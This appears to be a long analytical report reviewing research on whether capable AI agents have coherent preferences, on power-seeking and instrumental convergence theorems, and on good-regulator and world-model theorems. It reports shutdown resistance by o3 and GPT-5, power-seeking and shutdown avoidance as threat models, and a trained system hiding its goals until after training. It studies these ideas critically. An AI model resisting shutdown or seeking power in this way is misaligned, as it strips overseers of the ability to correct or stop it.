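Grace treats whether capable agents become coherent as a question for experiment. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function to the answers.

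If a model chose between each pair of outcomes by coin flip, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle. In the largest models, less than 1% did, and the share fell as scores on a general-knowledge exam rose. The value that more capable models placed on a lottery was also closer to the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

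That is good evidence of a trend toward transitivity but weaker evidence of one toward completeness. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose, but a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't indicate a gap in its preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let models answer "Equal" or "Depends" in moral dilemmas, though it left those answers out of its preference rankings. The graduate's case suggests that a better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether the choice changes.

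Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran something close to that test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and built a seven-step ladder from each, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. Each model compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model should choose a better version of an outcome over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a worse version, so they counted a ladder's comparison with a statement as coherent only if the model never chose a higher step less often than a lower one. On average, across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of these comparisons passed.

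The models knew which versions were better. When asked to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Nor did the pass rate rise steadily with model size, as the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 show:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
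| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped every version of GPT-5.4 but made GLM-4.5 less coherent. Developers often train small models to imitate larger ones, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size.

The pass rate is harsh because a single small dip fails all seven steps, and most dips were small. On average, a curve that never falls fitted the results very well, with an R² of 0.93. But the pass rate is also lenient, because a model passes if it doesn't respond to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6 had the highest score and also notably flat results, so its score may partly reflect insensitivity to the improvements.

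Mazeika and colleagues treat inconsistent answers as random noise around one ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) disputes this, reporting statistically significant intransitivity in every combination of model and dataset. One of its tests uses the rule that if A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least as often as either of those happens. Violations of that rule don't by themselves refute Mazeika and colleagues, whose model gives each outcome its own amount of noise. If A is much noisier than B, answers based on a single ranking can break the rule.

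Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a related failure when models estimate what a person would pay for things. The difference between the person's prices for two items should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. The models' answers did not fit any single utility function well. But the models were judging somebody else's preferences, and a model could do that badly while having coherent preferences of its own.

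Even a coherent ranking may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and these functions predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. The outcome was sometimes near the top of the model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. A panel of AI judges, who didn't know which was which, preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

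The models could have done better work. When Zhou and Ackerman also asked them to try hard, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time. Offering to fund something plainly harmful made the work worse. An expected utility maximizer with these rankings would have tried harder for the outcomes it valued, unless it doubted that the sponsor was real or thought its effort wouldn't affect who won. The experiment can't rule out either explanation.

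Choices with consequences inside the task may be a better guide. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from the actions they chose when outcomes were uncertain. The inferred preferences predicted later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. But they are specific to a task, and the coherence argument requires one utility function that covers everything an agent does.

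## Power-seeking theorems: do most goals favor avoiding shutdown?

Even if a capable AI maximizes expected utility, it might not resist shutdown, because it could be maximizing anything, including its chance of being switched off. The usual argument therefore adds that most goals give an agent reason to survive and gather power. Omohundro argued this in prose in 2008, and the best-known version is the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Bostrom argued that achieving some aims, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

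Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that power can be useful to an agent that doesn't pursue it. Money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe also requires an agent to pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and an agent can pursue some power without wanting nearly that much.

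### Counting relabelings

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized part of the thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, and its goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number that the agent collects as reward when it visits. The agent is idealized in that it always follows a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets its patience, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much.

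A state's power is how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over a range of reward functions R:

Power(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onward under R. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Then a shutdown state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one draw, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two other states has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

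To say what "most" reward functions favor, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and count the ways of reassigning its rewards to different states. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then choose between outcomes A and B. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can go to the three outcomes in six ways:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
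| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |

Staying on is best in four of the six rows. Swapping the rewards of shutdown and A turns each row that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on, and swapping the rewards of shutdown and B turns it into a different row that also favors staying on. If n outcomes are available by staying on, then staying on is best in n/(n + 1) of the cases, so 99 such outcomes give 99%.

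Thorstad restates two of the theorems. One state offers more options than another if, after relabeling the states, the routes through the world from the first include a copy of every route from the second. The first theorem is that a state with more options has at least as much power as the other for most reward functions. The second theorem concerns two actions leading to separate regions that the agent can't otherwise reach. If the first region offers more options, the first action is at least as likely as the second to be optimal for most reward functions. An even split among the relabelings counts as "most" here.

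The shutdown result also depends on the agent being patient. Turner and colleagues prove it for agents that maximize their average reward over an endless run and so ignore anything temporary. Thorstad writes that the second theorem covers shutdown at any discount rate, but his own example contradicts this. In it, the agent can shut down or enter a room that has an entrance, a spot where it can stay, and a spot it can only pass through. Suppose the agent discounts the future, and one state is worth 0 while all the others are worth 1. Where the 0 goes affects the agent's choice in three cases. The agent prefers shutdown in two of them, when the 0 is on the entrance or on the spot where it can stay, and prefers the room only when the 0 is on shutdown itself. This error doesn't weaken Thorstad's objections, since he grants the theorem to his opponents.

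The theory also doesn't make power-seeking optimal by definition. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one move gives access to three final outcomes, while another leads more directly to two of the same three. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the first move gives more power (3/4 against 2/3), but it is the best move only a third of the time, because the second move reaches the other two outcomes sooner.

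Turner and colleagues apply their result to Pac-Man. Running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes within reach, so a patient agent tends to avoid dying immediately, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score. The researchers only conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power, so citing the theorems as such a proof misinterprets them.

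### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it offers more options than the rest of the world, so by the second theorem most reward functions favor going there.

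The small example above behaves the same way. Suppose four dream outcomes replace shutdown, A and B remain, and each of the six outcomes gets a different reward. There are 720 ways to assign six different rewards, and a dream is the best outcome in 480 of them, or two thirds. When shutdown was a single outcome, it was best in one third.

Thorstad says that defenders of the theorems can accept the result, in which case engineers could remove the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the dreams about equally, because they are so alike. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply but points out that it no longer relies on counting outcomes. If the four dreams always have the same reward, they amount to one outcome, and the dream share falls back to one third. But an agent might also see no difference between A and B, which would raise the dream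 share to one half. The answer depends on how the modeler divides the world into outcomes, which the theorems don't determine.

He also objects that shutdown avoidance is the wrong conclusion for the argument to reach. Shutdown avoidance helps explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why an AI would try. Power, as Turner and colleagues define it, is only a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could want that for a goal such as saving the whales.

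Thorstad's remaining objection is that relabelings reveal little about how an agent could have turned out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes someone who enjoys robbery, but that doesn't show he could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of relabelings that favor crime without making him any more likely to have become a criminal.

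Suppose, for illustration, that staying on leads to 99 outcomes and shutdown to one, so that staying on is best in 99% of relabelings. If training makes shutdown 1,000 times as likely to get the top reward as any other single outcome, the chance that the agent prefers to stay on is 99/(99 + 1,000), or 9%. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that some relabelings may be more likely than others, but they replied that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

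Thorstad is more optimistic about designers, at least for language models. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the morality of the case, but weaker evidence about what it would do, because models' past actions predict their behavior better than their stated preferences do.

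He concludes that an argument from very few assumptions can't establish much. Anyone who predicts power-seeking should define power, explain how power in that sense leads to disempowerment, and state what they assume about the system's design, its ability to learn and its training.

### Agents with random desires

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis without such assumptions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia with randomly chosen desires. Every possible outcome has the same expected value to her, and how strongly she desires one outcome is independent of how strongly she desires another. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one would make her rich or save her life.

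With more than two actions, or with several choices in a row, Gallow finds that Sia is biased toward actions that leave less to chance, keep her desires as they are, or give her more choices later. A game that offers a different prize each day and ends when Sia takes one illustrates the third bias. With ten prizes, she takes the first only if she likes it better than the other nine, so she has a 90% chance of waiting.

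A bias toward having more choices is different from a bias toward survival. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to play roulette, because that route includes more choices. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give her more choices, since agents tend to force decisions on one another.

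Gallow warns that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be very unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will choose either. He concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth", but that these don't make catastrophe the default outcome.

Even the bias toward keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes the more basic point that arguments for instrumental convergence need an account of what it means to promote a goal.

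### Tarsney's partial defense

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier criticism by Thorstad. He agrees that nobody had yet formalized the general claim satisfactorily, but thinks it is partly right. His version drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time. Instead, an agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to one of a finite number of final outcomes, and it maximizes expected utility over those outcomes alone.

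Tarsney's random agent has a utility function drawn from an unknown distribution. He assumes only that swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, that the distribution rules out no range of utility functions, and that the agent is almost certain not to value all outcomes equally.

He takes power to be the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries over the outcomes. There are several ways to make "wide range" precise, and he proves a result for each:

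| What the more powerful option offers | Chance that a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | Above 50% |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | 100% |
| A relabeled copy of every lottery the other offers, and more | At least 50% |
| A relabeled copy of every lottery the other offers, with room to improve on each in every direction | Above 50% |

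The third result is weak because adding options to a choice doesn't always make agents more likely to take it. Suppose one choice gives outcomes X, Y and Z with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent pick between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping X and Y in the first choice gives the first of these lotteries, so the second choice contains a copy of the first plus an extra option. But agents that prefer X to Y take the first choice and agents that prefer Y to X take the second, so if the two preferences are equally likely, the two choices are too.

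The first two results don't depend on relabeling, and they cover some of Bostrom's examples. A dead agent has only one lottery left, over what happens without it. A living agent could presumably get the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival never reduces its options. Free information doesn't reduce them either, because the agent can ignore it. All-purpose resources such as money or computing power may improve the agent's chances whatever it wants, which would put them in the table's second row. Dreamland doesn't undermine this reasoning if an agent can also count sheep while it stays on.

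Tarsney and Gallow reach different conclusions partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow lets Sia care about which action she took. Being alive and doing nothing is then always a different outcome from being dead, and no action offers everything that another does, so the table's first two rows never apply. Tarsney's argument for survival works for an agent that cares only about what happens in the outside world. An agent that wants to be off, or that cares how it got its result, can reasonably choose shutdown.

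His results also partly support the inference that agents will pursue power because it is useful. If an option falls in the table's second row, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept at least a small risk to get it. But the size of that risk depends on the agent's goals, and he admits that real options rarely meet the row's condition, because most choices close off some possibilities.

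He then proves that any complete ranking of situations by power will fail to predict some choices of a random agent. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. A second option lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome (utility 0) and is happy with the rest (utility 1) gets 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives more power therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

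The thesis predicts behavior better when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost every expected utility maximizer would want that power, unless seeking it has large downsides or the agent already expects to do very well. Tarsney thinks the thesis may predict little in a world of many rivals where nobody can get close to total control.

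Tarsney doesn't claim that one agent's power always comes at another's expense. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever any of the others suggested, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents with conflicting goals who won't defer to each other are more likely to have to compete for power. Tarsney also doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals, but he does say that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

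### Goals that come from training

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) is the best-known attempt to extend the theorems to trained agents. Krakovna and Kramar consider every reward function under which the agent's behavior in training was optimal, and assume that the agent has learned one of these at random. The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach came up in training, so their rewards could be anything, and the counting argument still applies to them. If there are n states that a sufficiently patient agent can profitably keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the possible goals favor avoiding shutdown.

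The result depends on the assumption that no reward is negative, which Krakovna and Kramar list among their simplifications. In their model, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it collects the reward of a state it keeps returning to on every visit. With rewards of 1, 2 and 3, a patient enough agent stays on in all six orders from the earlier table. With rewards of −1, −2 and −3, it shuts down in all six, because staying on means receiving a negative reward repeatedly. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't have this problem, because its agent keeps receiving the shutdown state's reward too.

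The random choice of goal is a bigger assumption. Krakovna and Kramar cite the video game CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level may have learned the goal of getting the coin or of reaching the end. When other researchers moved the coin, the agent ran to the end instead of going to the coin, which was the wrong goal but closely related to the right one. A reward function that matched the training reward in every training level and was random everywhere else would be unlikely to send the agent to the coin or the end in a new level.

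Turner made the same complaint, citing a network he had studied, which other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network tended to go to that corner and look for cheese there, which very few of the goals compatible with its training would favor. Krakovna replied that the theorem was meant to predict power-seeking, not everything a network does. Turner agreed that power-seeking follows from the assumptions but thought they were already known to be false for some trained networks, so he was alleging what this report calls an application error.

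Turner changed his mind about his own work. In *2019 Review Rewrite*, he wrote that he was still excited about an early version of the theorems a year after posting it. But in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he called maximizing an objective an "unnatural or improper frame" for producing the kind of AI people want. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument also works for agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing the goal can redirect the agent's choice in enough different ways.

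By 2023 Turner regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on the theorems and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers. He now thinks calling reward functions "goals" misleads people. In practice, rewards adjust a network during training, and the network may never represent or pursue anything like them.

Some people expect training itself to encourage power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a system with broad, undesirable goals would behave well while it expected people to penalize misbehavior. The high reward it earned would reinforce those goals, and it would seek power more openly after training. This argument doesn't assume that goals are random, but it does assume that the system has already acquired broad, undesirable ones, and it is an informal prediction rather than a theorem.

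### What trained agents have done

In experiments, some simple agents have developed odd goals and gathered a resource well past the point of usefulness. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers had trained to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees where there were many of them, and chopped so fast in new environments that it deforested them. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will gather resources as a means to other goals, but neither agent was doing this. The key collector seems to have come to value keys for their own sake, because collecting them had coincided with reward in training.

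The shutdown experiments with language models suggest yet another cause. Telling o3 and GPT-5 to allow the shutdown ended nearly all of their resistance. The instruction didn't change which outcomes each model could reach by staying on, so a count of relabelings would have been the same with or without it.

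## The good regulator theorem: must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

The power-seeking theorems are about what a capable agent will want. An older argument holds that every agent that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. If that is true, people could in principle extract the model and use it to check the agent's plans. The usual source for the claim is *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), a paper in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals.

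Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory". They also applied it to the brain, arguing that it must learn by forming models of its environment. Their title became a slogan. Principia Cybernetica Web lists it as the *Law of Regulatory Models*, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports more than 1,700 citations of the paper.

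### What the proof shows

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, a system is in some random state, a regulator sees the state and acts, and the state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are and is zero if the same outcome always occurs.

Suppose a thermostat can see the weather, and the room reaches these temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit:

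| Action | Cold day | Mild day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Stay off | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Cool | 50 | 60 | 70 |

A thermostat that heats on cold days, stays off on mild days and cools on hot days always brings the room to 70 degrees, so the entropy of the temperature is zero. If it flips a coin on cold days between heating and staying off, and the three kinds of day are equally likely, the room reaches 70 degrees with probability 5/6 and 60 degrees with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Always choosing the more common outcome lowers the entropy, so an optimal regulator never mixes actions that lead to different outcomes. It may still mix actions that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity.

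The theorem is therefore that the simplest optimal regulator responds to each state of the system with one fixed action. The thermostat needs a rule with three entries, but it doesn't need a model of how heat moves through walls or a forecast of tomorrow's weather. It doesn't even have to infer today's weather, because the proof assumes that it detects the weather directly.

A fixed rule also need not depend on the weather. *A Straightforward Explanation* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that almost always brings the room to 350 degrees. If one setting did this in all weather, a thermostat stuck on that setting would have zero entropy and count as a good regulator. We could learn nothing about the weather from its behavior, so it is hard to see how it would be a model.

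The slogan is a misinterpretation of the theorem, which is correct but much weaker than the paper's title suggests. The 2022 post *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* calls the theorem "correct but trivial". Conant and Ashby wrote that one might seem able to make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions, but they believed their definition was substantial enough to avoid this.

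The slogan is still in use. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) criticizes people who cite the theorem as evidence that machines could be conscious, but fully accepts that regulation requires an internal model and says that a thermostat contains one.

### Two repairs

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, looked for conditions under which a regulator really must store information about the system. He first let it see only some evidence about the system's state. The simplest regulator that maximizes expected utility then acts as if it had worked out the probability of each state and discarded the evidence. But this describes only its behavior. To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, he needed four conditions:

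- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Its evidence arrives in two batches, and it must remember what it needs from the earlier batch until it decides.
- It stores as little information as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The later batch determines which decision problem it faces. The possible problems are varied enough that, for any two different beliefs about the system, at least one problem has a different best decision under each.

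Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must hold exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states given the earlier evidence, though it can encode them in any way.

Suppose a controller reads a barometer in the evening and decides the next morning whether to protect pipes from frost. If unprotected pipes freeze, they burst, which costs $100. The controller learns the price of protection only in the morning, and it should pay if that price is below $100 times the probability of frost. If the price is always $50, it only has to remember whether frost is more likely than not. If the price could be anything, it has to remember the probability, because at $35 it should protect the pipes if the chance of frost is 40% but not if it is 30%. If two barometer readings both mean a 30% chance, remembering which one it saw would waste memory.

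The controller's memory holds only a belief about tomorrow's weather, not an account of how weather works. A machine with spare memory could store the raw readings instead. Wentworth's theorem doesn't directly apply to neural networks, because training doesn't make them optimal or force them to store as little as possible. It would therefore be an application error to conclude from the theorem, as one commenter did, that networks trained on complex tasks will build and use internal models of their environments.

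Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept the claim that every good regulator has a model but defined "model" more loosely. They counted a regulator as good if, from some starting point, it can stay within a set of acceptable states forever. They proved that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently as evidence arrives.

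This covers even a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the belief an observer attributes to it, that the door is somewhere acceptable, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that engineers must start by building a model.

### Causal models from changes of decision

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a theorem about agents that cope with change. Their agent makes a single decision, such as a diagnosis, after observing part of its environment. The theorem has three main assumptions:

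- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine how good it is.
- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent decides nearly optimally after any of a large set of changes to the environment, including changes to things it can't observe. Somebody tells it which change has occurred.

We can then infer from the agent's decisions an approximate causal model of everything that affects its success, including which variables influence which. This is true in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as one where a variable affects how much the payoff varies but not its average.

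The method for extracting the model looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a painkiller is worth +3 to a patient with disease X and −1 to a patient without it, and a doctor must treat everyone in a group alike. A fraction q of the group comes from a ward where an unknown share p has the disease, and everyone else is healthy. Prescribing the painkiller is worth

q × (3p − (1 − p)) − (1 − q) = 4pq − 1

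per patient, so an optimal doctor starts prescribing when q reaches 1/(4p). If she starts at q = 0.625, p must be 0.4. An investigator who knows what the painkiller is worth can therefore learn how common the disease is without examining anyone. To find out whether another disease, Y, causes X, the investigator repeats the procedure for a ward where nobody has Y and a ward where everybody does, and compares the two values of p.

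If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the extracted probabilities grow in proportion to the expected utility the agent loses. The method can miss weak causal links but doesn't add false ones. Richens and Everitt also confirmed the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

Richens and Everitt tested the extraction method on 1,000 random environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when the agent could lose up to 30% of the difference in value between its two options, the method found the right causal structure about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They simulated these agents by calculating the best decision and choosing at random whenever the worse option was within the permitted loss. The test therefore supports the method but is not evidence about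 how trained systems behave.

### World models from either-or goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues considered an agent that handles many goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can always see the current one, and it can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action in one state leads to another state never changes. A world model, in their sense, is an estimate of all these probabilities.

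A goal is a sequence of steps or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent always chooses the same action in the same circumstances. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ limits how far the agent may fall short.

The extraction method gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot can try a door that opens with probability 0.7. Its goal is either to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in ten attempts, or to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times. For k = 6, the red option succeeds with probability 0.35, so an optimal robot presses blue. For k = 7, the red option succeeds with probability 0.62, so the robot presses red. The method estimates the door's probability of opening by subtracting one half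 from the value of k at which the robot switches to red and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 0.65. With 100 attempts, the estimate would be 0.695.

Richens and colleagues proved that, if P is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

A goal with ten attempts at the door has depth 21, and one with 100 attempts has depth 201. For an optimal robot, the bound is 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.05 at depth 201. If the robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, the bound at depth 201 is 0.14, the same as for an optimal robot at depth 21. Long goals can therefore reveal a lot about the environment even if the agent usually fails at them.

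The bound is much less helpful for rare events. If something happens with probability 0.001, the error at depth 201 can be as large as 0.003, three times the true probability. An agent can satisfy the theorem and still have a poor estimate of how likely a rare accident is.

Another theorem shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no world model. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. The thermostat in the table is like this, because it makes one choice with one immediate result.

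Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, then ran a simpler version of the method. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked well.

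However, these agents had an explicit world model and planned with it. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model from the agents' choices alone. It doesn't test the more surprising implication that an agent trained without an explicit model will acquire one anyway.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe and to agents that randomize their choices. A robot that flips a fair coin to choose a button succeeds at least half as often as the best possible robot, however often the door opens, but its choices reveal nothing about the door. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half for agents that randomize. With 100 attempts at the door and δ = 0.4, his bound on the error is 0.11 for an agent that randomizes, compared with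 0.06 for one that doesn't. He also proved a version that requires the agent to handle far fewer goals.

### Whether the agent uses the model

An agent need not use a model that someone can infer from its behavior. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it. They also note that the proof needs only about n goals to estimate each probability. In the door example, ten answers are enough: blue up to k = 6 and red from k = 7. A robot that can find the door and has those ten answers in a table "contains" an estimate of how often the door opens, even if it can't use that estimate for anything else.

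A table is less plausible for an agent with a wide range of goals. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no machine could store an answer for each. A compact model that the agent consults would be a natural alternative. But this argument is about limited storage, like Wentworth's third condition, and isn't part of the theorem.

Looking inside a system gives better evidence that it uses a model. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This is good evidence that the network uses the representation, though a representation of the current board is less than a model of how actions change it.

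The newer theorems still improve on older ones that fit beliefs and a utility function to an agent's behavior. As Richens and colleagues point out, the older theorems can assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, much as Shah's trick assigns a utility function to a twitching creature. The newer theorems recover facts about the actual environment. They also assume the agent is competent, which people can measure, instead of assuming its preferences obey axioms such as completeness.

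The good regulator theorem was a limited success. The four-color theorem turned out to be true even though Kempe's proof failed, but the slogan that every good regulator must be a model of its system is false as stated. A thermostat stuck at 350 degrees is a counterexample under Conant and Ashby's own definition of a good regulator. The narrower theorems that replaced it identify features of a task that make a model necessary, such as unpredictable decision problems, changes to the environment or goals with many steps. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether these theorems apply in practice, because real environments are rarely small, unchanging or fully visible. Extracting a model from an agent is also laborious. Even the 20-state test environment has 2,000 probabilities to estimate, and Richens and colleagues leave more scalable methods to future work.

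People are already using the newer result as a slogan too. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites it as proof that world models are "necessary for general-purpose agents" and then trains language models to simulate agents' environments. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions. The theorem doesn't address whether an agent needs a separate simulator, and an agent that met the theorem's conditions would already have a world model encoded in its policy.

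## Natural latents: a published proof refuted by a numerical counterexample

Even if people could extract an AI's world model, they might not be able to understand it, because two models can make exactly the same predictions and still describe the world in unrelated terms. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this problem famous. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) look for conditions under which one agent can be sure that its concepts translate into another's.

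Their work is part of a research program on the natural abstraction hypothesis. The skeptical essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes the hypothesis as the claim that some compact summaries of the world are "natural", meaning that a wide variety of minds will converge on them. If the hypothesis is true, people should find it easier to understand an advanced AI and to tell it what they want.

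### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell's agents, Alice and Bob, are idealized Bayesian reasoners. They observe two parts of the world and agree on the probability of every possible observation. Each explains the observations with latent variables, quantities the agent infers rather than observes, and Alice's may differ from Bob's.

*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* gives a simple example. Somebody rolls a biased die 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The latent variable is the die's bias, rounded to a reasonable precision, and it approximately meets two conditions:

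- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the bias, the first batch of rolls contains no further information about the second.
- **Redundancy.** Anyone can work out the bias from either batch alone.

Alice's rounding has to balance two conditions. Estimates of the bias from two batches will rarely match to six decimal places, but if she rounds too coarsely, the batches still share information about the digits she dropped. A latent variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent.

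In the core theorem, if one latent variable mediates between the batches and another can be computed from either batch alone, then the first determines the second. Once the mediator's value is fixed, the batches are independent, so the value of the second variable computed from one batch is independent of the value computed from the other. These two values always agree, which is possible for independent quantities only if neither varies.

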